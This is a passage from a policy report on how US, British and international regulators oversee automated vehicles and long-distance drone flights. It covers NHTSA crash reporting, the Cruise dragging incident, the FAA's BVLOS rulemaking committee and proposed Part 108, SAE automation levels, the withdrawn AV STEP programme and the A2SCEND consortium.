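Crash reports have worked reasonably well for finding patterns of problems in how automated vehicles drive, and a few detailed ones can be enough. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The agency was concerned about how Avride's system changed lanes, responded to other vehicles and dealt with stationary objects that partly blocked the lane ahead.

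Measuring safety is harder, mainly because the order does not require companies to report how far they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. NHTSA could fix this with a fairly small change to the form, which would probably help outside researchers more than any other amendment.

The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Companies had to log even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS removed hundreds of redundant records and judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. They did this by reading the descriptions one by one, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

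Jang used a language model to read 3,773 filings, which he reduced to 2,450 separate incidents. He found that companies filled in the same form differently. Waymo entered "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the "None" entries from 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and might think they represented the whole industry.

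The companies also write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the form's data on points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. Given only the company's account, the language model classified seven of these crashes the same way. The model made mistakes, so the companies did not necessarily mislead anyone, but Jang concluded that its answers reflected the companies' framing. He also found that many accounts left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. In about 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, such omissions led the model to classify the crash as too minor for the police.

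NHTSA revised the order in 2025, raising the threshold for property damage so that companies no longer had to report the most trivial incidents. This brought the data closer to what human drivers report. Covington describes the changes as modest and says they generally reduced the burden on companies. NHTSA also removed the zip code from the form in June, which made it harder for researchers to compare crashes with local human driving, but Waymo notes that the agency restored it in September.

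Even perfect crash reporting would leave out some of the problems robotaxis cause. For example, an incident in which a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it does not belong in a crash database.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

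Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day the company met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and other agencies and played a video of the crash, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the full video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators.

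The DMV gave a harsher account. The department said that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement ten days later from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the risk to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

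Cruise's written reports to NHTSA under the crash reporting order had also left out the dragging, which was the most important fact for anyone trying to find a defect. Another driver can knock a pedestrian into the path of a carefully driven car, but the automated system alone caused the car to move again. Someone who read only the first report would have had little reason to suspect the software.

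The penalties came much later than the suspension. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm because it shut down the service the company was trying to expand. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although high costs and growing competition also contributed.

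NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report more about its driverless operations, including mileage and traffic violations, for at least two years. This penalty gave the agency some of the data from one company that researchers would like from every company. Zoox's 2026 exemption includes similar duties from the start. It requires Zoox to hand over video and crash data after an incident, so NHTSA depends less on the company's own summary.

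## Industry committees, technical standards and the proposed US rule for long-distance drone flight

Before it drafts a drone rule, the FAA usually sets up a rulemaking committee to ask companies and other interested groups what the rule should contain. It did so for small drones in 2008, flight over people in 2016, remote identification in 2017 and flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in 2021.

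### How a rulemaking committee works

The FAA chooses the committee's members and writes a charter that sets its tasks and deadline. Congress exempted these committees from the law that makes most federal advisory groups meet in public, so their working groups can meet in private. Competitors can then speak more freely, but outsiders cannot see who argued for a recommendation or what members gave up to reach agreement.

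An agency can settle important questions in a committee's charter before the members meet. The FAA asked the BVLOS committee how to make such flights routine and economically viable as well as safe. The uses it named were inspecting pipelines and other long structures, gathering industrial data, delivering small packages and spraying crops. Members could discuss noise and environmental effects, but the agency had already chosen routine flight as the goal.

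Three working groups of the FAA BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee first gathered information on community concerns, the market and obstacles in the existing regulations. Five new groups then drafted recommendations. Because of the pandemic, the full committee met online. It held ten plenary sessions and commented on seven complete drafts, according to its *Final Report* (2022). Observers came from NASA, the US military and the aviation regulators of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and Australia.

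The committee finished drafting on 24 February 2022 and sent ballots to its 86 voting members the next day. Members could accept the report, accept it with exceptions or reject it, which required a letter of dissent. On 10 March the committee submitted about 70 recommendations and draft text for a new Part 108 of the aviation regulations.

A committee's advice has no legal force, so the FAA was free to use or ignore any of this. The agency also still had to put its own proposal out for public comment. The business aviation association NBAA (2022) noted at the time that the FAA would deliberate and then decide what to do. The FAA took nearly three and a half years to publish a proposal.

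### Who sat on the BVLOS committee

The report lists every member's vote. Sorted by their main business, the members voted like this:

| Sector | Members | Accepted, with or without exceptions | Rejected | Abstained or sent no ballot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone makers, operators, service companies and their trade groups | 29 | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| State, local and tribal governments and public-sector associations | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
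| Energy, rail, insurance, media and other users of drones | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Crewed aviation, including pilots, controllers and manufacturers | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Test sites, universities and standards bodies | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Telecoms and consumer electronics | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hobbyist and aviation diversity groups | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Civil liberties and environmental groups | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
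| Airports | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 86 | 63 | 10 | 13 |

The sorting takes some judgement. The Aerospace Industries Association, for instance, counts here as crewed aviation but also represents drone makers. The committee's own tally has one more acceptance and one fewer missing ballot than its list of names.

Drone companies and their trade groups held a third of the committee's seats. Together with telecoms companies and businesses that use drones, they held just over half. Nearly three-quarters of the members accepted the report, but this is weak evidence that the people who would share the air with the drones were satisfied. The groups that represent airline pilots, private pilots, helicopter operators and makers of small aircraft all rejected it, as did Airbus. The crewed-aviation members that accepted it were the air traffic controllers' union, the Flight Safety Foundation and Air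 Methods, an air ambulance company.

Air Methods also co-chaired the committee with Amazon. Drone companies or their trade groups led six of the eight working groups, and a railway and a drone test site led the other two. Zipline, a drone delivery company, led the group on community interests.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to this arrangement in a letter included in the FAA BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022). It wrote that industry "led the [committee], set its agenda, and dominated in numbers". The foundation wanted operators to disclose their privacy practices and communities to have some control over the drones above them, but it got voluntary practices and a plan to educate the public. It also said that technical jargon shut newcomers out of discussions whose policy consequences were not obvious,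 and it suggested a separate committee for groups from outside aviation.

The letter praises FAA staff as helpful and open, which makes its criticism of the committee more credible. Even a more balanced committee might not have produced a privacy rule, because the FAA has long held that it has no authority to write one. The News Media Coalition had the opposite complaint. It accepted the report but denied its claim that members had reached a "general consensus" on considering privacy legislation.

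### What the committee asked for

The committee wanted the FAA to set an acceptable level of risk for all BVLOS flights, no stricter than the fatality rates of general aviation (mostly private and small business aircraft). The FAA would set one figure for people in other aircraft and another for people on the ground, and operators could choose how to meet them.

This gives companies a known target, which they said they lacked when they applied for waivers. But general aviation's fatality rate is measured per flight hour, and drones could fly many more hours. GAO cites an FAA forecast of more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025. A million drones each flying an hour a day would log 365 million hours a year. Crewed aircraft flying by sight logged about 25 million in their peak year, by the committee's figures. At the same fatality rate per hour, the drones would cause more than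 ten times as many deaths.

The committee also drew up a matrix that sorts flights into levels by what the operator does before take-off to avoid people and aircraft. A drone that stays close to a power line, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, and crosses over people only briefly is in the lowest level. The operator could decide whether the drone had the basic capabilities the rule required. A drone that flies in open airspace and spends longer over people is in the highest level, and would need equipment that met FAA-accepted standards for protecting aircraft and people.

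The members rejected population density as a good measure of risk on the ground. They cited a survey in which people spent 87% of their time in buildings and 6% in vehicles, so a census figure greatly overstates how many people a falling drone could hit directly.

### How remote identification went from committee to equipment

Many of the committee's recommendations depend on consensus standards that the FAA would accept as a means of compliance. The FAA has already done this for remote identification, in which a drone broadcasts its identity, position and altitude, and the location of its operator or take-off point, so that police can identify who is responsible for it.

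The committee the FAA convened in 2017 recommended radio broadcasts and reports over the internet as possible methods for drones to identify themselves. ASTM's F3411 standard, first issued in 2019, covered both. It specified a message format so that one receiver could read signals from different manufacturers' drones.

The FAA initially proposed that most drones use both methods. Commenters objected to the cost, the loss of privacy and the need for an internet connection, and the final rule of January 2021 required only the broadcast. It set out what a drone must transmit and how accurately, but left the message format open. Manufacturers therefore needed an accepted method, which involves several steps:

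1. A standards body or company submits a method to the FAA.
2. The FAA checks it against the rule, adds conditions if necessary and publishes its acceptance.
3. A manufacturer designs and tests a drone using that method.
4. The manufacturer files a declaration of compliance for the model.
5. The FAA decides whether to accept the declaration, and can later audit the manufacturer or withdraw its acceptance.

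ASTM revised F3411 in 2022 and wrote a companion document, F3586, which explains how to use F3411 to meet the American rule. The FAA accepted F3586 that August, with additions of its own, 19 months after the rule and only about a month before manufacturers had to comply. The agency then delayed enforcement, until March 2024 for operators.

Industry therefore wrote much of the technical detail, but it did not get the rule it wanted. Drone companies had hoped to use internet reports for traffic management, and in 2022 the BVLOS committee was still urging the FAA and security agencies to find a way to restore them. A court challenge to the rule also failed.

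A drone can meet the remote identification standard and still be hard to detect from the air. One researcher told GAO that some beacons have enough range for a pilot to notice the drone and avoid it, while other compliant beacons reach only a fraction as far. The FAA designed the system to help police identify drones, and this variation in range means it cannot be relied on to prevent collisions with crewed aircraft.

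### What the FAA proposed in August 2025

Under the proposed Part 108, a company would need a permit or a certificate to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. Permits would cover smaller fleets and lower-risk work. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds with its package. A certificate would allow larger operations but require a formal safety management system and closer FAA oversight.

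Either kind of approval would cover an area of operation, so the company would not have to apply for each flight. It would appoint a supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators to monitor the drones. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

Manufacturers would declare that their designs met accepted standards, as they do for remote identification, but the standards would cover the airworthiness of the whole aircraft. The public could comment on the proposed rule, but not on standards that the technical committees had not finished.

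The proposal follows the committee's advice in some places and departs from it in others:

| Subject | Committee, March 2022 | FAA proposal, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest drone | 800,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, similar to a light sport aircraft | 1,320 pounds |
| Airworthiness | Manufacturer's declaration for small drones; special certificate for larger ones on flights with more risk to people below | Manufacturer's declaration for all sizes |
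| Risk to people below | Single acceptable level of risk, with little weight on population density | Five categories based on population density |
| Staff | Remote pilot certificate with a new BVLOS rating | No pilot certificate; company supervisor and flight coordinators |
| Traffic management services | Voluntary, with a study of when to require them | Required to prevent conflicts between drones |
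| Safety reports | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position | Yield to drones at low altitude away from airports | Yield to drones, with several exceptions |
| Flight close to structures | Drone has right of way within 100 feet | Drone has right of way within 50 feet of certain infrastructure |

The right-of-way provisions are the best evidence that the committee influenced the proposal. Part 107 requires drones to yield to all other aircraft, so giving some drones priority was a major change. The FAA also adopted the committee's main distinction, between aircraft that broadcast their position and those that do not. The declarations of compliance are weaker evidence, because the FAA had already used them in its 2021 drone rules, before the committee first met.

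The FAA's proposal is looser than the committee's advice on some points and stricter on others. It would make it easier for companies to staff their operations and get heavy drones approved, but it would also require them to report more data and use traffic services that the committee wanted to keep voluntary. On data, the proposal is closer to the position of the committee's safety subgroup, which had suggested reporting requirements in the first phase and wanted the agency to commit to using the results.

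The North Texas evaluation of drone traffic management also influenced the FAA's proposed rule. Companies there committed to a common standard, and according to GAO, the FAA says in its proposal that it learned from the evaluation that industry can govern many aspects of such a system itself. This links a trial to a proposed rule much more clearly than the FAA's general claims about its pilot programmes do. The evaluation supports letting companies run the services, but it provides little evidence about how drones should avoid crewed aircraft.

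### The right-of-way dispute

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone with a receiver can pick up the signal and move away from the aircraft. But the FAA requires the equipment only in certain airspace, so some gliders, balloons, crop dusters and low-flying helicopters do not have it. The committee reported in 2022 that about 107,000 of 220,000 active general aviation aircraft had the equipment.

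Drones can receive ADS-B signals from other aircraft, but the FAA generally forbids small drones from transmitting them because large numbers of drones could overload the frequency. Pilots therefore cannot use the system to find small drones.

Under the proposal, drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B or a new portable device. Other crewed aircraft would generally have to yield to drones. Ryan explains that drones would still have to avoid aircraft that broadcast nothing when those aircraft are arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or flying over the most densely populated areas.

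The committee argued that pilots are already poor at seeing other aircraft. It estimated that they notice in time about 70% of the aircraft in view, and can see only a quarter of the surrounding airspace from a typical cockpit. Multiplying the two suggests that pilots notice 17.5% of nearby aircraft in time, assuming traffic is equally likely to come from any direction. But a small plane is often much faster than a drone, so it will mostly meet drones ahead of it, where the pilot can look. The figure for those encounters could be higher, although drones are also harder to see than crewed aircraft. In one experiment, pilots on approach to land spotted a small drone in only 12 of 40 possible encounters, and in 3 of 22 when it was hovering.

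The committee also argued that collisions would be rare because most crewed aircraft away from airports fly at least 500 feet up, while drones would stay below 400 feet. It thought that drones would save lives by taking over dangerous low-altitude jobs, such as crop spraying and power line inspection. It also thought that pilots would have a reason to buy broadcasting equipment.

Some of the committee's numbers were poorly suited to the question. The main text of its report should not have relied on a rate of about four collisions per billion flight hours, because that rate came from a study of encounters between aircraft on instrument flight plans and aircraft flying by sight, and most crewed aircraft near the ground fly by sight. A footnote puts the collision rate for flights by sight at one per 1.08 million hours, more than 200 times higher. The rate in open country is probably lower than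 the footnote's figure, since many of those collisions happen near airports, where the committee's right-of-way change would not apply.

The committee estimated 2.2 collisions per 100 million hours for flights close to structures, using radar tracks along a power line. This evidence is more relevant, but it covers only one stretch of line and came from a project by Xcel Energy, a utility that took part in the committee.

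The evidence that pilots rarely see drones also counts against making pilots yield to them. The US Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association told the FAA in 2022 that a hang glider pilot cannot give way to a drone they have not noticed. The committee answered that a drone would still have to avoid any aircraft it detected. But a drone that detects only aircraft that broadcast their position cannot avoid a glider without a transmitter. If the glider pilot has not noticed the drone either, the main protection is that few such aircraft fly low.

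General aviation groups therefore want every drone to detect all aircraft, using a camera, microphones or ground radar as well as an ADS-B receiver. The FAA has approved each of these technologies for at least one operator, so the idea is feasible. Drone companies object that extra equipment adds weight, which could make a collision worse. Microphones also pick up wind and traffic, aircraft and birds can be hard to tell apart on camera, and ground radar keeps the drone within a limited area. Most of the more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers the FAA had approved by December 2025 relied on ADS-B.

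A cheap portable transmitter would reduce the conflict, since pilots who carried one could keep the right of way. The FAA tested prototypes in 2024 and found that the signal weakened depending on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses can compound one another. The device also needs approval from the communications regulator, and some pilots do not want to be tracked.

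In an earlier attempt, the FAA wrote performance standards for a simpler beacon, called TABS, for aircraft without ADS-B. The committee's right-of-way plan treated TABS as an alternative way for pilots to keep priority, but by the time of GAO's review no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the cost, so the standard had not helped pilots.

The government's statements about ADS-B are hard to reconcile. FAA officials told GAO that the committee's plan did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft that may switch it off. The FAA's proposal adds exceptions and a portable device but keeps the committee's basic arrangement. In December 2025, four months after the proposal appeared, Transportation Department officials said that ADS-B alone was not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

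Past accidents cannot show whether long-distance drone flights would be safe under different right-of-way rules. The National Transportation Safety Board had opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States since 2006, and it attributed five to collisions with crewed aircraft. But nearly all drone flights in that period took place under rules that required the drone to yield to other aircraft, and most stayed within the operator's sight.

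### GAO's findings and the final rule

GAO's February 2026 review focused on what will follow ADS-B, the current system for broadcasting aircraft positions. The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically by about 2035, using technology that does not yet exist. Its planning documents schedule work on detecting and avoiding other aircraft from 2024 to 2030, but list milestones only for 2025 and 2026. Officials said they had limited resources and had prioritized the rule and waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

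GAO recommended that the FAA settle roles, costs and milestones, and the Transportation Department agreed. Congress wants a plan for the future airspace by May 2027, so the FAA may have to choose its right-of-way rule before it knows what will eventually replace ADS-B.

The proposal drew roughly 3,100 comments by October 2025. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period, but only on right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible. An agency that wants to change a proposal substantially generally has to let the public comment first, so the FAA may have been considering changes, or it may just have wanted a stronger record before defending its original plan.

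The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. Ryan reported that the rule was still under White House review on 3 December. The FAA had not published the final text by 5 December, two days before Congress's deadline.

Manufacturers cannot use the new system until the rule is published and the FAA has accepted standards for them to meet. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for commercial growth. If acceptance took as long as it did for remote identification, the first declarations would come in mid-2028. Acceptance could be quicker this time, because standards bodies have had more than a year to study the proposal.

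### SORA, a method written by regulators

For many BVLOS flights, the European Union lets operators use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, to show that a flight is safe enough to authorise. Aviation authorities from around the world, including the FAA, developed SORA through a group called JARUS. Experts from the authorities led the writing and consulted industry on drafts. Britain adopted its own version in 2025.

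An operator first describes the flight, then scores the risk to people below using the drone's size and speed and the number of people in the area. Measures such as a parachute can lower the score. The operator separately assesses the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. The two results determine an assurance level from I to VI, and higher levels require more safeguards and stronger evidence. For low-risk flights the operator's own declaration may be enough, but at higher levels an independent body must check some safeguards.

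Under the 2019 version of SORA, for example, a drone less than a metre across flying beyond visual line of sight over thinly populated countryside would normally need level II in uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet. The same flight in controlled airspace would need level IV, because the drone would be more likely to meet other aircraft.

SORA can handle flights that a general rule did not anticipate, but officials have to review each application, and Part 108 is meant to reduce this case-by-case review. European regulators have partly dealt with the problem by publishing ready-made assessments for common operations. In its first phase, the BVLOS committee's safety subgroup praised SORA and wanted a similar process for American flights that fell outside the general rule.

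The method also differs in how it treats aircraft that do not broadcast. Under the 2019 version, a drone must detect about 50% of all nearby aircraft where the risk of meeting one is low, and about 90% where it is moderate. If nearby traffic matched the American fleet as the committee described it, a drone that relied on ADS-B alone would detect a little under half, which is close to the lower requirement but far below the higher one.

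## How jointly written vehicle standards entered regulation, and where they did not

Regulators have readily adopted the vocabulary that engineers agreed on for automated vehicles, but have had much more trouble turning joint work into a rule about how well such a vehicle must drive. This is hardest in the United States, where federal standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against them. Britain and the United Nations have left more to the judgement of an approval authority.

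### The SAE levels of automation

SAE published J3016, its classification of driving automation, in 2014. It has six levels, which depend on how much of the driving the system does and what it still expects of a human:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
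| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

An automated driving system (ADS) is a driving system at Level 3 or above. It may work only under narrowly defined conditions. For example, California approved Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, only for driving on highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour.

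NHTSA published its own five-level scheme in 2013 but switched to SAE's in 2016. Its request for comment on a safety framework, published in the Federal Register (2020), used SAE's definition of an ADS. California's testing regulations use the levels to determine which vehicles need a permit. SAE has revised J3016 several times but kept the names, numbers and distinctions of the original levels, as Connected Automated Driving's *Standardisation Bodies* notes. That stability is useful to governments that have written the levels into their rules.

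The rules cite the standard, so its influence is clear. But the levels only describe how the driver and the system divide the driving, and a Level 4 car could still drive terribly. A system's level also depends on what its maker designed it to do, which gives companies some say over which rules apply to them. Tesla told California's DMV that its Full Self-Driving feature was Level 2, even though it could steer through city streets, so Tesla did not need a permit to test it as an automated vehicle.

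### Safety documents written by industry

General Motors, Ford, Toyota and SAE founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in 2019, a year after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A Ford executive said the aim was "to expedite development of standards that can lead to rule making", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Other developers joined later, including Zoox and the truck company Torc Robotics in November 2023, when the AVSC also announced a best practice for remote assistance (Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, 2023).

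Members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium agree on a practice, publish it, and then offer it to SAE and other standards bodies as the basis for a formal standard. A small group of companies can do this quickly. The consortium also describes its work as turning members' viewpoints into "a unified industry voice for ADS safety", which makes it partly an advocacy body. Uhrinek (2024) reports in SAE's magazine that NHTSA has asked the consortium for feedback on some of the agency's studies. But no federal vehicle standard requires any of the consortium's best practices.

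The standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 in 2020. Its committee was broader and included insurers, academics and government agencies. The standard tells a developer how to build a safety case for an autonomous product. The developer might claim, for example, that its car detects pedestrians well enough at night. It must explain why the claim follows from its evidence, and address a long list of things it may have overlooked, such as people in unusual clothing. An independent assessor checks the case, and the developer must keep checking that its assumptions hold once the vehicle is on the road.

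UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular road test. This makes it adaptable to very different vehicles, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same argument is good enough, which is a serious obstacle to making it a federal standard.

### What AV STEP would have required

AV STEP, which NHTSA proposed on 15 January 2025, would have made safety cases part of federal oversight without making them a condition of selling a car. The agency wrote that the "data, methods, and metrics" for standards on ADS performance "do not yet exist", and it hoped the programme would help supply them. Because AV STEP was voluntary and set no vehicle standard, it probably did not have to meet the legal requirement that such standards be objective.

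Companies could have applied whether or not their vehicles needed an exemption from existing standards. Those that did need one would have had a new exemption process written for automated vehicles. The programme then had two levels of participation:

- **Step 1** was for vehicles with a specially trained person who watched the system continuously and could intervene.
- **Step 2** was for vehicles without such a person.

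NHTSA expected a more mature system at Step 2. A company could enter different vehicles at different steps and apply to move up as its system improved, according to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025).

An applicant would have described where and how its vehicles operated, how they would obey traffic law, and what they would do when the system failed. It would also have submitted a data management plan and an independent assessment of its safety case. The assessor would have examined the applicant's engineering, organisation and operations, and how far it followed industry standards. This could have given standards such as UL 4600 a practical role in federal decisions.

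NHTSA would have set each participant's terms in a letter. Participants would have reported at regular intervals, after specified events, and when they made certain changes. The agency planned to publish much of the information in both the applications and the reports.

Before admitting a company to the programme, NHTSA would have judged whether it had followed a careful process and had the resources to deal with problems, because the agency acknowledged that existing tests "cannot conclusively determine an ADS' safety". A company could satisfy NHTSA on both points and still build a car that drove badly, so admission would not have meant that a vehicle was safe, and the reports after admission mattered.

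### Why NHTSA withdrew AV STEP

Automotive Dive reported that eighteen organisations, including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the US Chamber of Commerce, backed such a programme before NHTSA published its proposal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) welcomed the proposal as "finally, a plan for a national AV deployment program" and pointed out that it would remove the cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles.

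The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) was much less enthusiastic once it had studied the terms. In its March 2025 comments, it warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit of taking part for most applicants. It also wanted federal rules to override state ones. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, thought the terms would add burdens and restrictions without any meaningful safety benefit.

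The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory because it thought unproven technology should not operate on public roads in unpredictable conditions. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, also criticised the programme and endorsed the Transport Workers Union's comments.

NHTSA gave low expected participation as a central reason in its withdrawal notice of 26 June 2026, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A "key intention" had been to oversee "a substantial volume of ADS operations", but the comments suggested that participation would be "minimal". The agency also cited disagreement over federal and state roles, and concerns about the independent assessment, which it had considered an "essential element". Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA concluded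 its newer work on exemptions and crash reporting served its goals better.

The prediction about participation is plausible, although the evidence for it came from companies that had an interest in less demanding terms, and a developer that says it will stay out of a voluntary programme may be bargaining. Most developers used vehicles that already met federal standards, so they did not need NHTSA's approval. The agency had also made AV STEP's main reward less valuable by speeding up ordinary exemptions, although the cap on numbers still applied to them.

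By withdrawing the whole proposal, NHTSA gave up its most developed plan for getting comparable safety information from several companies. Zoox's exemption contains some similar reporting duties, but they apply only to Zoox. NHTSA could instead have kept the independent assessment and cut the reporting, or offered companies more in return.

### What an objective standard has to do

The 1972 case *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* explains what US law means by an objective vehicle standard. NHTSA wanted cars to protect their occupants automatically in a crash, and planned to measure this with test dummies. The court found that the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough, so two tests of the same car could give different results. It held that compliance must depend on instrument readings from a repeatable test, not on anyone's opinion.

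This matters more where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

A brake test can meet this demand because the stopping distance from a given speed is a single number. Driving as a whole has no agreed equivalent. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that studies comparing automated vehicles with human drivers vary in scope and results. Morrison (2026) recalled in *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* that, during the first Trump administration, NHTSA worried that the endless variety of traffic might make objective standards for driving impossible. He said the technology and the understanding of it had since progressed, and that the agency was looking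 at ways to regulate.

UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver, based on Japanese work. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

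Suppose the car cutting in is 10 metres per second slower and keeps a constant speed. The driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres before braking, about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and about 3.9 metres at full braking, so a gap of more than about 21 metres is enough to avoid a collision. If an automated car starts with a 25-metre gap and still hits the other vehicle, the calculation shows, without expert opinion, that it did worse than the model.

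This works because the situation has only a few important quantities and the right response is to brake. The incidents that prompted NHTSA's current effort were more complicated. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Other companies' vehicles had obstructed emergency crews. NHTSA could probably write a repeatable test for a school bus with its stop sign out, but a test for a firefighter waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road would be harder to write.

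If NHTSA fixes every detail of the tests, a developer can tune its software to those exact cases. Letting testers vary the details covers more of real traffic, but a manufacturer then needs to know the permitted range in advance and has to show that its car passes throughout it. Software updates add to the work because they can change how a car drives after it has passed.

### A2SCEND and the first federal performance standard

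NHTSA has not yet proposed a standard for driving performance. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists a planned rulemaking that would start by asking the public how to assess ADS performance. NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", such as particular manoeuvres or responses, and to write a test for each. The tests would account for where the system is supposed to drive and how the company intends to use it.

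Much of the technical work may come from A2SCEND, a consortium that NHTSA announced in July 2026. The agency is funding it through a cooperative agreement with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, the SAE affiliate that also runs the AVSC. NHTSA put the budget at $5 million over three years, a small fraction of what Germany and its industry spent on PEGASUS, which studied only motorway driving. Members may also contribute staff and data, but NHTSA gave no figure for this.

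The consortium's first job is to develop competency standards within a year, in time to support a federal rule. It may then look for repeatable ways to measure good driving in ordinary conditions, and for warning signs that predict crashes before many have happened (Morrison, *SAE ATS Keynote*). NHTSA has separately invited developers to its test centre in Ohio to help work out the tests.

A2SCEND has a much clearer route into regulation than the FAA's drone pilot programmes had. NHTSA has told the consortium which rule the results should inform and when it needs them. But the schedule is very tight. Morrison said in January that changing a vehicle standard takes seven years on average, from research to final rule, and officials want to finish this one before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The consortium will be working until about the middle of that year, so any rule that met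 the deadline would have to rely mostly on its early work.

NHTSA announced A2SCEND without naming its members or explaining who would vote on the results, whether safety groups could join, or whether the consortium would publish its data. These terms matter because the companies that help choose the tests will later have to pass them, and each has an interest in tests that suit its own system. NHTSA would still have to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but outsiders will find it hard to challenge a pass mark without seeing the data behind it.

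Morrison has also suggested negotiated rulemaking for lighting and tyres, two old and highly technical areas. In this process, an agency brings together a committee of interested groups to agree on a proposed rule. The law requires the agency to seek a balanced committee, which generally has to meet in public. A research consortium does not automatically have to seek balanced membership or meet in public. Covington told its clients in June that the next year and a half offered industry "a window of uncommon opportunity" to help shape vehicle safety rules (*Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

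The AVSC's work may reach federal documents sooner through guidance. NHTSA is replacing its 2017 guidance for developers chapter by chapter and has opened a docket for comments for one year. The planned subjects include remote assistance, on which the AVSC already has a best practice. Unlike a standard, guidance does not have to be objective, but companies are free to ignore it.

Joint research may already have contributed to simpler changes. In 2018 NHTSA began working with industry and safety experts to identify where its standards assumed a human driver and how to rewrite them. The fourth and final volume of that research, published in December 2025, covered 81 standards and their test procedures. By July 2026 the agency had proposed changes to five standards. Its proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement, for example, would keep the required stopping distances. The research plausibly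 shaped these proposals, though NHTSA could also have identified the brake pedal requirement on its own.

### British specifications and the Automated Vehicles Act

The British government paid for several of its early technical documents through the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body. A sponsor pays for a publicly available specification (PAS). BSI appoints a technical author and a steering group, consults on a draft and publishes the result, usually faster than it could produce a full standard. The series included documents on safety cases for trials, the data needed to investigate incidents, and the training of safety operators.

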